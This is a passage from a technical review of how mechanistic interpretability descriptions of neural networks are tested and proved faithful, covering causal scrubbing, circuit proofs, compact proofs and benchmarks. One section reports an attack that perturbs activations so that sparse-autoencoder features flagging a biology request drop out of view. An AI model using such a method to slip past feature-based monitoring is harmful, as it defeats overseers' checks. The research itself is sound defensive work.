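The fit is weaker in text that looks natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) generated text with a language model while adding one of eight feature directions to the model's residual stream. At each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the correct belief state with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped between all eight without regard to the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from detecting traces of the current direction, and only about 0.08 from learning which direction tends to follow which.

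The small transformer did seem to learn the ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each direction, using only text from before the first change, and compared all 2,520 ways of arranging eight points in a circle. The true order fitted best. For the control network, the true order ranked around the middle.

### Estimates from an incomplete explanation

Probability can also express what an analyst does not know about a fixed quantity. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, has tried to formalise this with heuristic estimators. A heuristic estimator $\mathbb{G}$ is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns a best guess $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. It treats parts of the expression as independent until it is given an argument that they are connected.

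*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs the estimate is 78, which is exact. The sum is fixed throughout, so the estimate changes only because more of the digits are known.

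An explanation of a network could serve as the set of arguments. Suppose a harmful output requires two neurons to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs (invented figures). Without further information, the estimated probability that both are active is 0.01%. An argument that the two neurons respond to the same feature could raise this estimate to as much as 1%. Even a partial explanation would therefore give an estimate, and researchers would refine it with each part they explained.

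Christiano and colleagues require that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of this is

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \,\big|\, \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi') \qquad \text{for } \Pi' \subseteq \Pi .$$

Before the estimator sees the first digit, its prediction of its own next estimate should be 90, since it has no information about whether the proof will raise or lower that estimate. An estimator could satisfy this equation trivially by treating expressions that contain $\mathbb{G}$ as a special case. A stricter alternative requires zero average error over a known set of problems. But for one such set, products of correlated normal variables, Christiano and colleagues prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm can do it.

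*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) lists six properties that an estimator should have, including agreement with proofs, and reports that no known estimator has them all. Heuristic estimators are therefore still a specification for a tool and cannot yet be used to annotate a real circuit.

### Following a distribution of inputs

Abstract interpretation analyses a program on all its inputs at once by tracking coarse categories of values, such as "negative", "zero" and "positive". The classical version gives guarantees for the worst case. The probabilistic version tracks how likely each category is, so it describes the average case.

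Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) apply probabilistic abstract interpretation to neural networks in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*. In their smallest example, two inputs each take a whole number from −3 to 3 with equal probability, and two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. The sum is zero or less for 28 of the 49 input pairs and positive for the other 21, so both neurons are zero with probability 4/7 and positive with probability 3/7.

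To analyse a layer, the method spreads each category's probability evenly over the values in it, applies the layer, and sorts the results back into categories. Chaining layers this way can lose information about how neurons' values are related. In the example, the two neurons are always equal, so a later neuron that computes the ReLU of the first minus the second is always zero. But the category "both positive" does not record that they are equal. If the method spreads its probability over all 36 pairs of values from 1 to 6, the first neuron exceeds the second in 15 of them, and the later neuron appears to be active on $\tfrac{15}{36} \times \tfrac37$, or about 18%, of inputs.

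Zhang and Wiklicky also analysed a classifier of handwritten digits. An image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so they reduced it to 16 blocks that are either dark or bright, which leaves 65,536 patterns. They found, for example, that a bright top-left corner makes the answer "3" more likely. They left networks with many dimensions, which include every language model, to future work. Even if the method scaled to these networks, it would describe how often events occur inside them and not the algorithm that produces those events.

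### Arithmetic from thousands of small rules

The best evidence that some learned computation has no short program comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four language models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network raise the logit of the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5%) are enough for nearly all of this effect, or 3,200 for each of the four operations. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for an operation are used only for that operation.

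Each neuron applies a weak rule. One neuron is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a pattern of digits. If neuron $n$ has activation $a_n$ and writes the vector $v_n$, the MLP's output is the sum $\sum_n a_n v_n$, so the rules combine by addition.

Suppose three rules each add 1 to the logits of the numbers they cover. The first covers 150 to 180. The other two, invented for illustration, cover 140 to 160 and numbers that end in 8. No single rule picks out the correct answer, 158, but it is the only number that all three cover. It therefore gets a total of 3, while 148, 155 and 168 each get 2.

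Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into rule types. Switching off the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts that rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. Removing neurons from several types that fit a given prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from types that did not fit.

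The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. On prompts the model got wrong, no fewer neurons applied than on prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The program `x - y` is much shorter than a list of 3,200 weighted rules, but it would never predict an error.

Random choices do not shorten such a list. The network's sum is deterministic, and a faithful program for it is ordinary but very long code. A probabilistic program could be shorter if it recorded only the types of rule and treated the rules' exact weights as noise. It might then predict how often the model fails, but not on which prompts.

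*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether the same neurons work when arithmetic is written as a formula, a line of Python or a word problem. In three Llama models, a small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the successful run used the same two numbers, so the copied activations may simply have transferred the answer.

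The neurons' labels were less stable than their importance. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had the same set of rule types in every format, ranging from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. A description that labelled each neuron by its behaviour on formulas would need corrections for most of them on code and word problems.

### One formula in many pieces?

The long list may partly result from the method. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule themselves, and they acknowledge that these human categories may differ from the model's. They also studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, and they think models that read one digit at a time might give different results.

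A different unit of description might turn many rules into one. In a joint review of circuit research on Neuronpedia, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen cite evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. Transcoders applied to the same task find lookup features for particular combinations of numbers, and these features don't show the helix. Units that each read part of a helix would be expected to look roughly like the neurons that respond to a range or to a last digit. A thousand weak rules and one geometric formula could therefore describe the same computation. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as real but only part of the mechanism. Nobody has settled the question by testing whether a formula predicts the model's errors as well as the list of rules does.

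The review opens with a more general reason to expect long descriptions. Lindsey and colleagues compare AI models to living organisms because both are complex systems whose mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them. Biologists describe life at several levels, from molecules to ecosystems, with different models at each. Lindsey and colleagues expect that understanding AI will likewise take "a patchwork of conceptual models and tools". If they are right, using one language to describe every circuit would be as awkward as using one to describe both protein folding and food webs.

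The comparison does not rule out short programs, though. Classical genetics, which they mention as a landmark theory, is close to being a short program. Each parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random, and biologists can use this rule to calculate how often a trait will appear in the offspring. The rule was useful long before anyone knew the molecules involved.

### Short programs from small networks

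The evidence on the other side, such as the short D-RASP programs that Huang and colleagues recovered, comes from small networks. The closest comparison with arithmetic in language models is work on small networks trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Nikankin and colleagues note that researchers found identifiable mathematical algorithms in these networks.

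These results are compatible. Training a network only on modular addition tends to favour learning a single method, whereas a language model is trained on occasional sums among billions of other sentences. More training may not replace the weak rules. In Pythia-6.9B, they were already the main mechanism at the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic well, and they remained so at the later checkpoints that Nikankin and colleagues examined. D-RASP's failures on networks that do not generalise to longer inputs are also consistent with those networks using many weak rules, but a failed decompilation cannot show that a network does so.

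There is very little direct evidence for probabilistic programs in particular. Huang and colleagues' decompiler produces D-RASP, the methods of Hayes and Michaud produce Python, and McCoy's method produces equations. None of them produces a program with random choices and conditioning. D-RASP comes closest, because its programs end in a softmax and so output a distribution.

The work on belief states does not fill this gap, because the researchers wrote the hidden Markov model themselves and then looked for its belief states. A decompiler would have to find the hidden states and their transition probabilities from the weights alone. Infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences, so its answer would not be unique. But Shai and colleagues point out that every process generated by a hidden Markov model has a minimal representation, which would give the decompiler a definite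 target. Small transformers trained on known processes would be a natural test, because the decompiler's output could be compared with the correct answer.

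## Testing and proving that a description is faithful

Researchers check a description against its network in four main ways, listed here in rough order of strength.

| Check | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs on sample inputs | Descriptions that give wrong answers on ordinary inputs | A different algorithm with the same answers |
| Substitute the description for part of the network and run the rest | Descriptions whose results the rest of the network cannot use | Errors that later layers absorb |
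| Change internal values and compare the effects | Descriptions with the wrong intermediate steps | Errors under changes that nobody tried |
| Prove a bound for every input in a set | Exceptions anywhere in the set | Errors outside the set, or in something the bound does not cover |

The match accuracy of a decompiled program is a check of the first kind, and interchange intervention accuracy is one of the third kind. A proof is the strongest check only for the property it covers. For example, one could prove that the backward scan for induction agrees with the idealised two-head network on every four-letter string with a single match, but the scan would still give the wrong answer after an experimenter swapped the marks.

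### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) introduced a general method so that researchers would not have to design a new ablation for every claim. In this method, a hypothesis specifies which information each part of the network uses. If the hypothesis is right, other information can vary without making the network's predictions worse. The method therefore replaces each activation with one from another input that matches the original on the information that is supposed to matter, and measures how much worse the predictions become.

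For the usual two-head account of induction, the replacements on "k r m k" might be:

| What the induction head reads | What should matter | A permitted replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Key at position 2 | The previous token is "k" | Key at position 2 of "k t m r" |
| Value at position 2 | The token is "r" | Value at position 2 of "m r t k" |
| Query at position 4 | The token is "k" | Query at position 4 of "t m r k" |

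The method makes similar replacements at the other positions. If the account is complete, the head still finds position 2 and copies "r". If the key also carries information about the token two places back, the replacement destroys that information and the prediction gets worse.

The score is the share of the head's benefit that survives. If $L$ is the average prediction loss,

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{without the head}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{without the head}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

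*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that, in a two-layer attention-only model, expanding the usual account of induction to cover more tokens and heads raised this score, the share of the loss reduction explained, from 35% to 89%. If the head lowered the loss by 0.20 (an invented figure), the usual account would leave 0.13 of that unexplained and the expanded one about 0.02.

A broader hypothesis tends to score higher on this test because it permits fewer replacements. The claim that every activation depends on the whole input permits none, so it scores 100% even though it explains nothing. A score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how specific the hypothesis is. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with such broad claims and making them more specific while watching the score.

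The percentage of loss recovered can also overstate how good a hypothesis is. Chan and colleagues tested a hypothesis about how a small network classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One version recovered 72% of the loss, leaving a loss of 1.22. Always predicting a 26% chance of "balanced", the share of balanced strings in the data, gives a loss of only 0.57. The network's predictions are very confident, so scrambling them produces a much higher loss than guessing does. A hypothesis can therefore recover most of that loss and still predict worse than a constant.

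### Scores that depend on the ablation

Most tests of a circuit disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. The experimenter has to replace each disabled activation with some value, such as zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different prompt.

The choice of replacement values can change what is tested. Suppose a head outside the circuit writes the same vector on every prompt, and later heads rely on it. Replacing the head's output with zero removes the vector and breaks the circuit, while replacing it with its average keeps the vector and leaves the circuit intact. Or suppose the task is to choose between two names, and the replacement values come from a prompt with different names in the same order. The disabled parts then still carry the position of the repeated name, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

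In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation could greatly change a circuit's score. They concluded that published scores partly reflect researchers' choices. In their view, the ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform.

The scale of the score depends on the ablation too. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the common formula

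$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers for the circuit $C$, the full model $G$ and the fully ablated model $\varnothing$. If the gap is 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit, the circuit scores 0.75 when full ablation gives a gap of 0. If full ablation instead makes the model prefer the wrong answer by 4, the same circuit scores 7/8, or about 0.88.

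Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit to work for every value that the disabled parts could take over a continuous region of inputs, rather than for a single replacement value. They use a program called a verifier to prove that it does. They applied this standard to circuits in four small image networks that an ordinary search had found by replacing disabled parts with zeros or averages. Only 33% to 63% of these circuits met it, depending on the network and the method. Circuits found with the verifier met it by construction and were about the same size.

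Even with a fixed ablation, a high score does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding, the task of identifying which object is in which box.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
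| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit shares 28% of its edges with both separate circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and the other 2% are in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, and the score did not show this.

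A circuit may also fail on variants of the task it was found on. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of names or making a sentence passive, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on retrieving the eighth.

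The evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker within a task than in the deliberate mixtures. When only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other. Circuits that failed to transfer in either direction still shared many edges, with a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for those that transferred both ways. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one before searching for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to be tested.

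### Four axioms for an interpretation

A single score for a whole circuit cannot show which step of a description is wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out axioms for testing each step separately and all the steps together. The idea comes from abstract interpretation.

Split both the network and the description into the same number of steps. Let $x_i$ be the network's activations after step $i$, and $s_i$ the description's value after running its own steps from the beginning. The function $\alpha_i$ translates activations into the description's terms, and $\gamma_i$ translates back. Let $h_i$ be the description's $i$-th step, $y$ the network's normal output, and $N_{>i}$ the rest of the network after step $i$. On all but a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, the two quantities in each row must be equal:

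| Axiom | First quantity | Second quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(x_i)$ | $s_i$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(x_i)$ | $h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(x_{i-1}))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $y$ | $N_{>i}(\gamma_i(s_i))$ |
| Component replaceability | $y$ | $N_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(x_{i-1}))))$ |

The equivalence axioms compare internal values, while the replaceability axioms put the description's values into the network and compare outputs. The component version of each axiom gives every step the network's own previous value, so an error in one step cannot affect the next. The prefix version runs the description from the start, so errors can build up.

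Passing the component tests does not guarantee passing the prefix tests. If each step has an error of at most $\epsilon$, the best provable bound on the error of the first $i$ steps together is $i\epsilon$. At 5% per step, this bound reaches 100% after 20 steps and so guarantees nothing. For replaceability, even this weak bound requires extra assumptions, such as every step of the network being reversible.

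Unlike causal scrubbing, both kinds of equivalence compare the description's intermediate values with the network's. Palumbo and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from Scheurer and colleagues. A network stores $1/x_0$ at some node, while the description stores $x_0$ there and adjusts the later steps to give the same output. Causal scrubbing swaps the node's value only between inputs with the same $x_0$. Those inputs also have the same $1/x_0$, so the swap changes nothing and the wrong description gets a perfect score. Interchange interventions also miss the error.

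The axioms can rule out the wrong description if $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ have to be linear, because no linear function turns $1/x_0$ into $x_0$ for more than two positive values. If the translations are unrestricted, $\alpha$ can compute the reciprocal, and the wrong description satisfies the axioms. The translations therefore need to be restricted for the same reason that the alignment map does in causal abstraction.

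### A network that checks logical formulas

Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. A short example of a formula is "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)". Each formula they used had ten clauses and up to five variables, so it had at most 32 possible assignments. The network was right 99.76% of the time.

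Their description has three steps. The first layer parses the tokens into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons each test whether particular assignments satisfy the formula. The network then outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active. They wrote two versions of the middle step. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. In the detailed version, a small decision tree for each neuron can also account for assignments that make the neuron less active.

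Palumbo and colleagues estimated each error rate on test formulas and reported the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. These are the results when the description runs from the beginning:

| Description up to | Internal values differ | Output changes after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| List of clauses | less than 0.004% | 4.2% |
| 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| 34 neurons, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

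The simple version predicts the neurons less accurately but preserves the output better, so a researcher who tested only outputs would choose the less accurate account of the internal steps. The internal test counts even one wrong neuron out of 34 as a failure, but the last step needs only one active neuron, so most of these errors don't change the output.

The substitution results also depend on the value $\gamma$ assigns to active neurons. A neuron counts as active if its value is above 0.5, but $\gamma$ assigns 2 to every active neuron. When Palumbo and colleagues removed this amplification, the output changed on 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists. Several moderately active neurons may need to add up before the network's answer changes, which a plain "or" does not express.

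To see how errors spread, they replaced each clause in the description's list with a random one 1% of the time. The results of the component tests for the later steps did not change, but in the prefix tests the error in the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

### Modular addition and the choice of equality

The second case study tests an existing account, by Nanda and colleagues, of a one-layer network that adds two numbers modulo 113. In this account, the network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ at five frequencies $w_k$. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, and then chooses the answer $c$ that maximises

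$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) .$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

The description passed all four axioms with no mismatches. But the axioms require exact equality, which continuous values almost never meet, so for the middle step Palumbo and colleagues counted two values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the description failed on every input. Passing the axioms shows that the description's intermediate values work as well as the network's, but it is weak evidence that the two are numerically close.

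Palumbo and colleagues also explain how to apply the axioms to the circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between two names. They did not run the test because the published account of the circuit does not specify how the model combines the outputs of heads that do the same job, or whether the signal that suppresses a repeated name represents the token, its position or both.

The redundancy in that circuit would also make errors in a description harder to detect. If two heads hold copies of the same information, replacing one with a wrong description may change nothing, because the other still supplies the right value. Testing them properly means replacing several parts at once, in every combination. Palumbo and colleagues give a preliminary axiom for this, but no one can check it efficiently in its present form.

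### Circuits with proofs

All the tests so far use samples, so a circuit can pass them and still fail on inputs that nobody tried. Hadad and colleagues prove agreement for every input in a small region around each sample. If $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ is the circuit with the other parts fixed, they require

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \qquad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region.}$$

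To prove that a circuit is faithful, one method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses a verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than $\delta$. To find the circuit, the method starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

They compared this with the same search using samples alone, producing about 100 circuits for each of four image networks. Each circuit had to cover three images.

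| Network's task | Parts in the network | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a runway | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

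Most circuits that agreed with the network on the sampled images failed on some nearby image, although a proved circuit needed only a few more parts. But the guarantee is limited. For digits, the region allows each pixel to change by at most 0.01, and $\delta$ allows the logit of the correct digit to differ by 2. When Hadad and colleagues widened the region to 0.05, none of the circuits checked only on samples held. The proved ones needed an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so a guarantee over a wide region may require almost the whole network.

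The search can also prove that a circuit is minimal, in one of several senses. Suppose a network computes the XOR of several parts (true if an odd number of them are true), and its output equals $x_2$. Three of the parts are $v_1 = x_2$ and $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ gives the right output because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which is correct on its own. A search that removes one part at a time can therefore stop before finding the smallest circuit.

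If adding parts to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, the simple search ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the guarantee covers both the inputs and the values of the disabled parts, the second region contains the first, and activations from different inputs can occur in any combination. A smaller circuit made of different parts may still exist. Hadad and colleagues approximate the smallest circuit by collecting small groups of parts whose removal breaks the network and looking for the smallest set that includes at least one part from every group.

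None of the four networks is a language model, and the largest has 72 parts. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

### Compact proofs

A different kind of proof uses the description to show that the network performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63.

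A description can shorten the proof that a network is correct. Suppose a network that finds the largest number in a list does so by attending mostly to that number and copying it. We can then calculate, for each pair of numbers, how much more attention the larger one gets, and how strongly the network raises the logit of a number it attends to. If these margins outweigh the worst possible contribution from everything else, the network is right on every list they cover. The proof is shorter because it checks pairs of numbers instead of whole lists.

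When a description is used to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, the length of the proof measures how much the description compresses the network, and the guaranteed accuracy measures how much of the network the description accounts for. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful descriptions gave better guarantees.

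The main obstacle was "structureless error", the many small deviations from the described algorithm that follow no evident pattern in a trained network. A short proof cannot examine these deviations one by one, so it has to assume the worst case for each. These worst cases add up from step to step, and the guarantee can become useless even though the deviations mostly cancel out in practice.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the approach to one-hidden-layer networks that learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proofs also exposed a gap in earlier explanations of this kind of network, which had seemed satisfactory but gave no useful guarantee. These networks are also tiny, and structureless error would accumulate more in deeper ones.

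### Bounding the error of a stand-in

So far, proofs about language models have covered only single layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied transcoders and sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers read in place of the model's own activations. They first tested whether the same features stay strongest when an attack changes a sentence's wording. For each sentence, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after the attack, and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The table gives the overlap in the worst layer, first when one word could change to a synonym and then when a language model rephrased the sentence.

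| Model | Sparse autoencoder: synonym, rephrased | Transcoder: synonym, rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62, 0.33 | 0.46, 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37, 0.12 | – |

An overlap of 0.27 means that about 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.05 means that about 2 did.

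In Ladner and Althoff's main example, the input is a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 concern biology, and the attack pushes all four out of the top eight. To construct the attack, Ladner and Althoff took the activations produced by small changes such as "someone" to "somebody", and searched the space between them for a point that suppressed the biology features. There may be no actual sentence that produces that point, so the example shows that the features are fragile near ordinary activations, but not that an ordinary synonym hides them.

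Stable features would not be enough to make a stand-in faithful, because a transcoder that always reported the same harmless features would have perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound its error. For a set $\mathcal H$ of activations around a sentence, they look for the smallest $\delta$ they can prove in

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \qquad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal H ,$$

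where $\mathrm{TC}$ is the transcoder and the norm takes the largest difference in any coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder, the original activation takes the place of the MLP's output.

The method computes the bound by passing the whole set of inputs through both networks at once. It handles linear steps exactly and replaces each nonlinear function with a straight-line approximation plus an interval large enough to contain the error. The resulting bound may overstate the largest difference between the networks but never understates it. An attack that searches for the largest difference gives a lower bound, so the true value lies between the two.

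In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap is not just due to a weakness in the proof method. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than sparse autoencoders, whose task is easier because they reproduce their own input. In layer 1, Ladner and Althoff proved that the sparse autoencoder's error was below 1, but changes in wording shifted the model's own activations by similar amounts.

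Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 sparse autoencoder to keep the bound small. This cut the proved bound by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. The reduction in the bound is for a sparse autoencoder, so it does not describe the gap between an MLP and its transcoder. They regard fewer features as easier to interpret, but warn that a faithful stand-in can still lack a feature for something unsafe.

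Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay in the top 20. The proof calculates the range of values that each feature can take over the set of inputs. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can exceed its lowest value. The low number may not reflect a flaw in the sparse autoencoder. A faithful stand-in should change when the model does, and GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

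Each proof covers a single layer, and only inputs near one sentence. Extending the proofs to a whole model would require every possible output of one layer to fall within the set of inputs covered for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the covered set was still about five times too small. The median proof took 1.4 minutes on a laptop, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than the looseness of the bounds.

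### Networks with a known answer

None of these methods can measure how often researchers find the right description, because nobody knows the true algorithm of an ordinary trained network. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using networks built to run a known algorithm. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs and the weights that Tracr compiles from them. GPT-4 Turbo could write only 57 of 101 programs, so Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand.

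Compiled weights are unrealistically tidy, so for *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained transformers by gradient descent to follow a chosen algorithm. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and rewarded the network for producing the output predicted from the algorithm. They also penalised any effect on the output from parts outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, but the circuit is still known.

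*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), has four tasks and five models, mostly ordinary language models but including one from InterpBench. One part compares methods for finding circuits. The best methods estimate each connection's effect from gradients or train a mask over the connections. The other part compares methods for finding a variable in the activations. Distributed alignment search did best, though it has the advantage of being trained on the variable to be found. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

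Failure on a network with a known answer is strong evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence that the method will work on ordinary models. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler recovered most Tracr programs because the weights had such a simple form, and the penalty in InterpBench removes the backup heads and stray contributions that complicate real circuits. MIB includes those complications, but it has no correct circuits for ordinary models, so it scores circuits there by how well they preserve behaviour.

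Circuits from the mixed datasets of Rai and colleagues would pass a behavioural test even though they combine two mechanisms. A benchmark network built to contain one mechanism per task could not reveal this mistake. A network trained to solve the same task in two ways, with a record of which inputs use which, would show whether a method can tell the two mechanisms apart.

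## Combining descriptions and deciding when two are the same

Most published circuits explain one behaviour each. To explain a longer computation, researchers would have to join several descriptions, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. They would also need a way to tell when two descriptions, perhaps of different networks, represent the same algorithm.

### What has to match at the boundary

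Suppose one researcher describes a previous-token head and another describes an induction head. Their descriptions can be combined only if the induction head reads what the previous-token head writes, in the same subspace and with the same meaning. If one researcher takes that subspace to encode the token's identity and the other takes it to encode the token's position, the descriptions can't be combined, even if each has passed its own tests.

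Each description also needs a stated range of valid inputs. Engineers state this range in an assume–guarantee contract, which *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines as a pair $(A, G)$. $A$ lists the assumptions about a component's inputs, and $G$ lists the guarantees about its outputs that hold whenever $A$ does. To connect two components in series, the first one's guarantees must imply the second one's assumptions, as *∂CBDs* (2026) requires for diagrams of connected blocks.

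For example, an account of the previous-token head might guarantee that in texts of up to 1,000 tokens, every mark's strength is between 0.9 and 1 (invented figures). An account of the induction head can follow this one if it assumes strengths of at least 0.8, but not if it assumes at least 0.95, even if it was right about every text its author tried.

Composition removes the variables that only connect the parts, so the joint contract covers the text and the prediction but not the marks. A notation should also keep the separate contracts, because the joint one does not describe what happens when an experimenter swaps two marks.

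### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose each of three descriptions is off by at most 0.01 when it gets the right input, and each part can magnify an error in its input up to threefold. After the first part, the error is at most 0.01. The second part can triple this to 0.03 and add its own 0.01, which makes 0.04. The third can turn that into $3 \times 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.13$. In general, if every part has its own error $\epsilon$ and magnifies incoming error by a factor of at most $L$, the bound after $n$ parts is

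$$e_n = L\,e_{n-1} + \epsilon = \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

| Magnification $L$ | Bound after 3 parts | Bound after 10 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 295 |

These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. But a description that gives its own error without a magnification factor provides no bound for a chain. A description's range of valid inputs must also include the slightly wrong values it receives from the previous part.

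Exact reconstructions of every component recover the behaviour of the whole, but with a tolerance of 0.01 per component, the whole can be off by 0.13 after three components. This qualifies a claim by Gauderis and colleagues, who require each component's explanation to be accurate within a tolerance $\epsilon$ and argue that reconstructing every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole.

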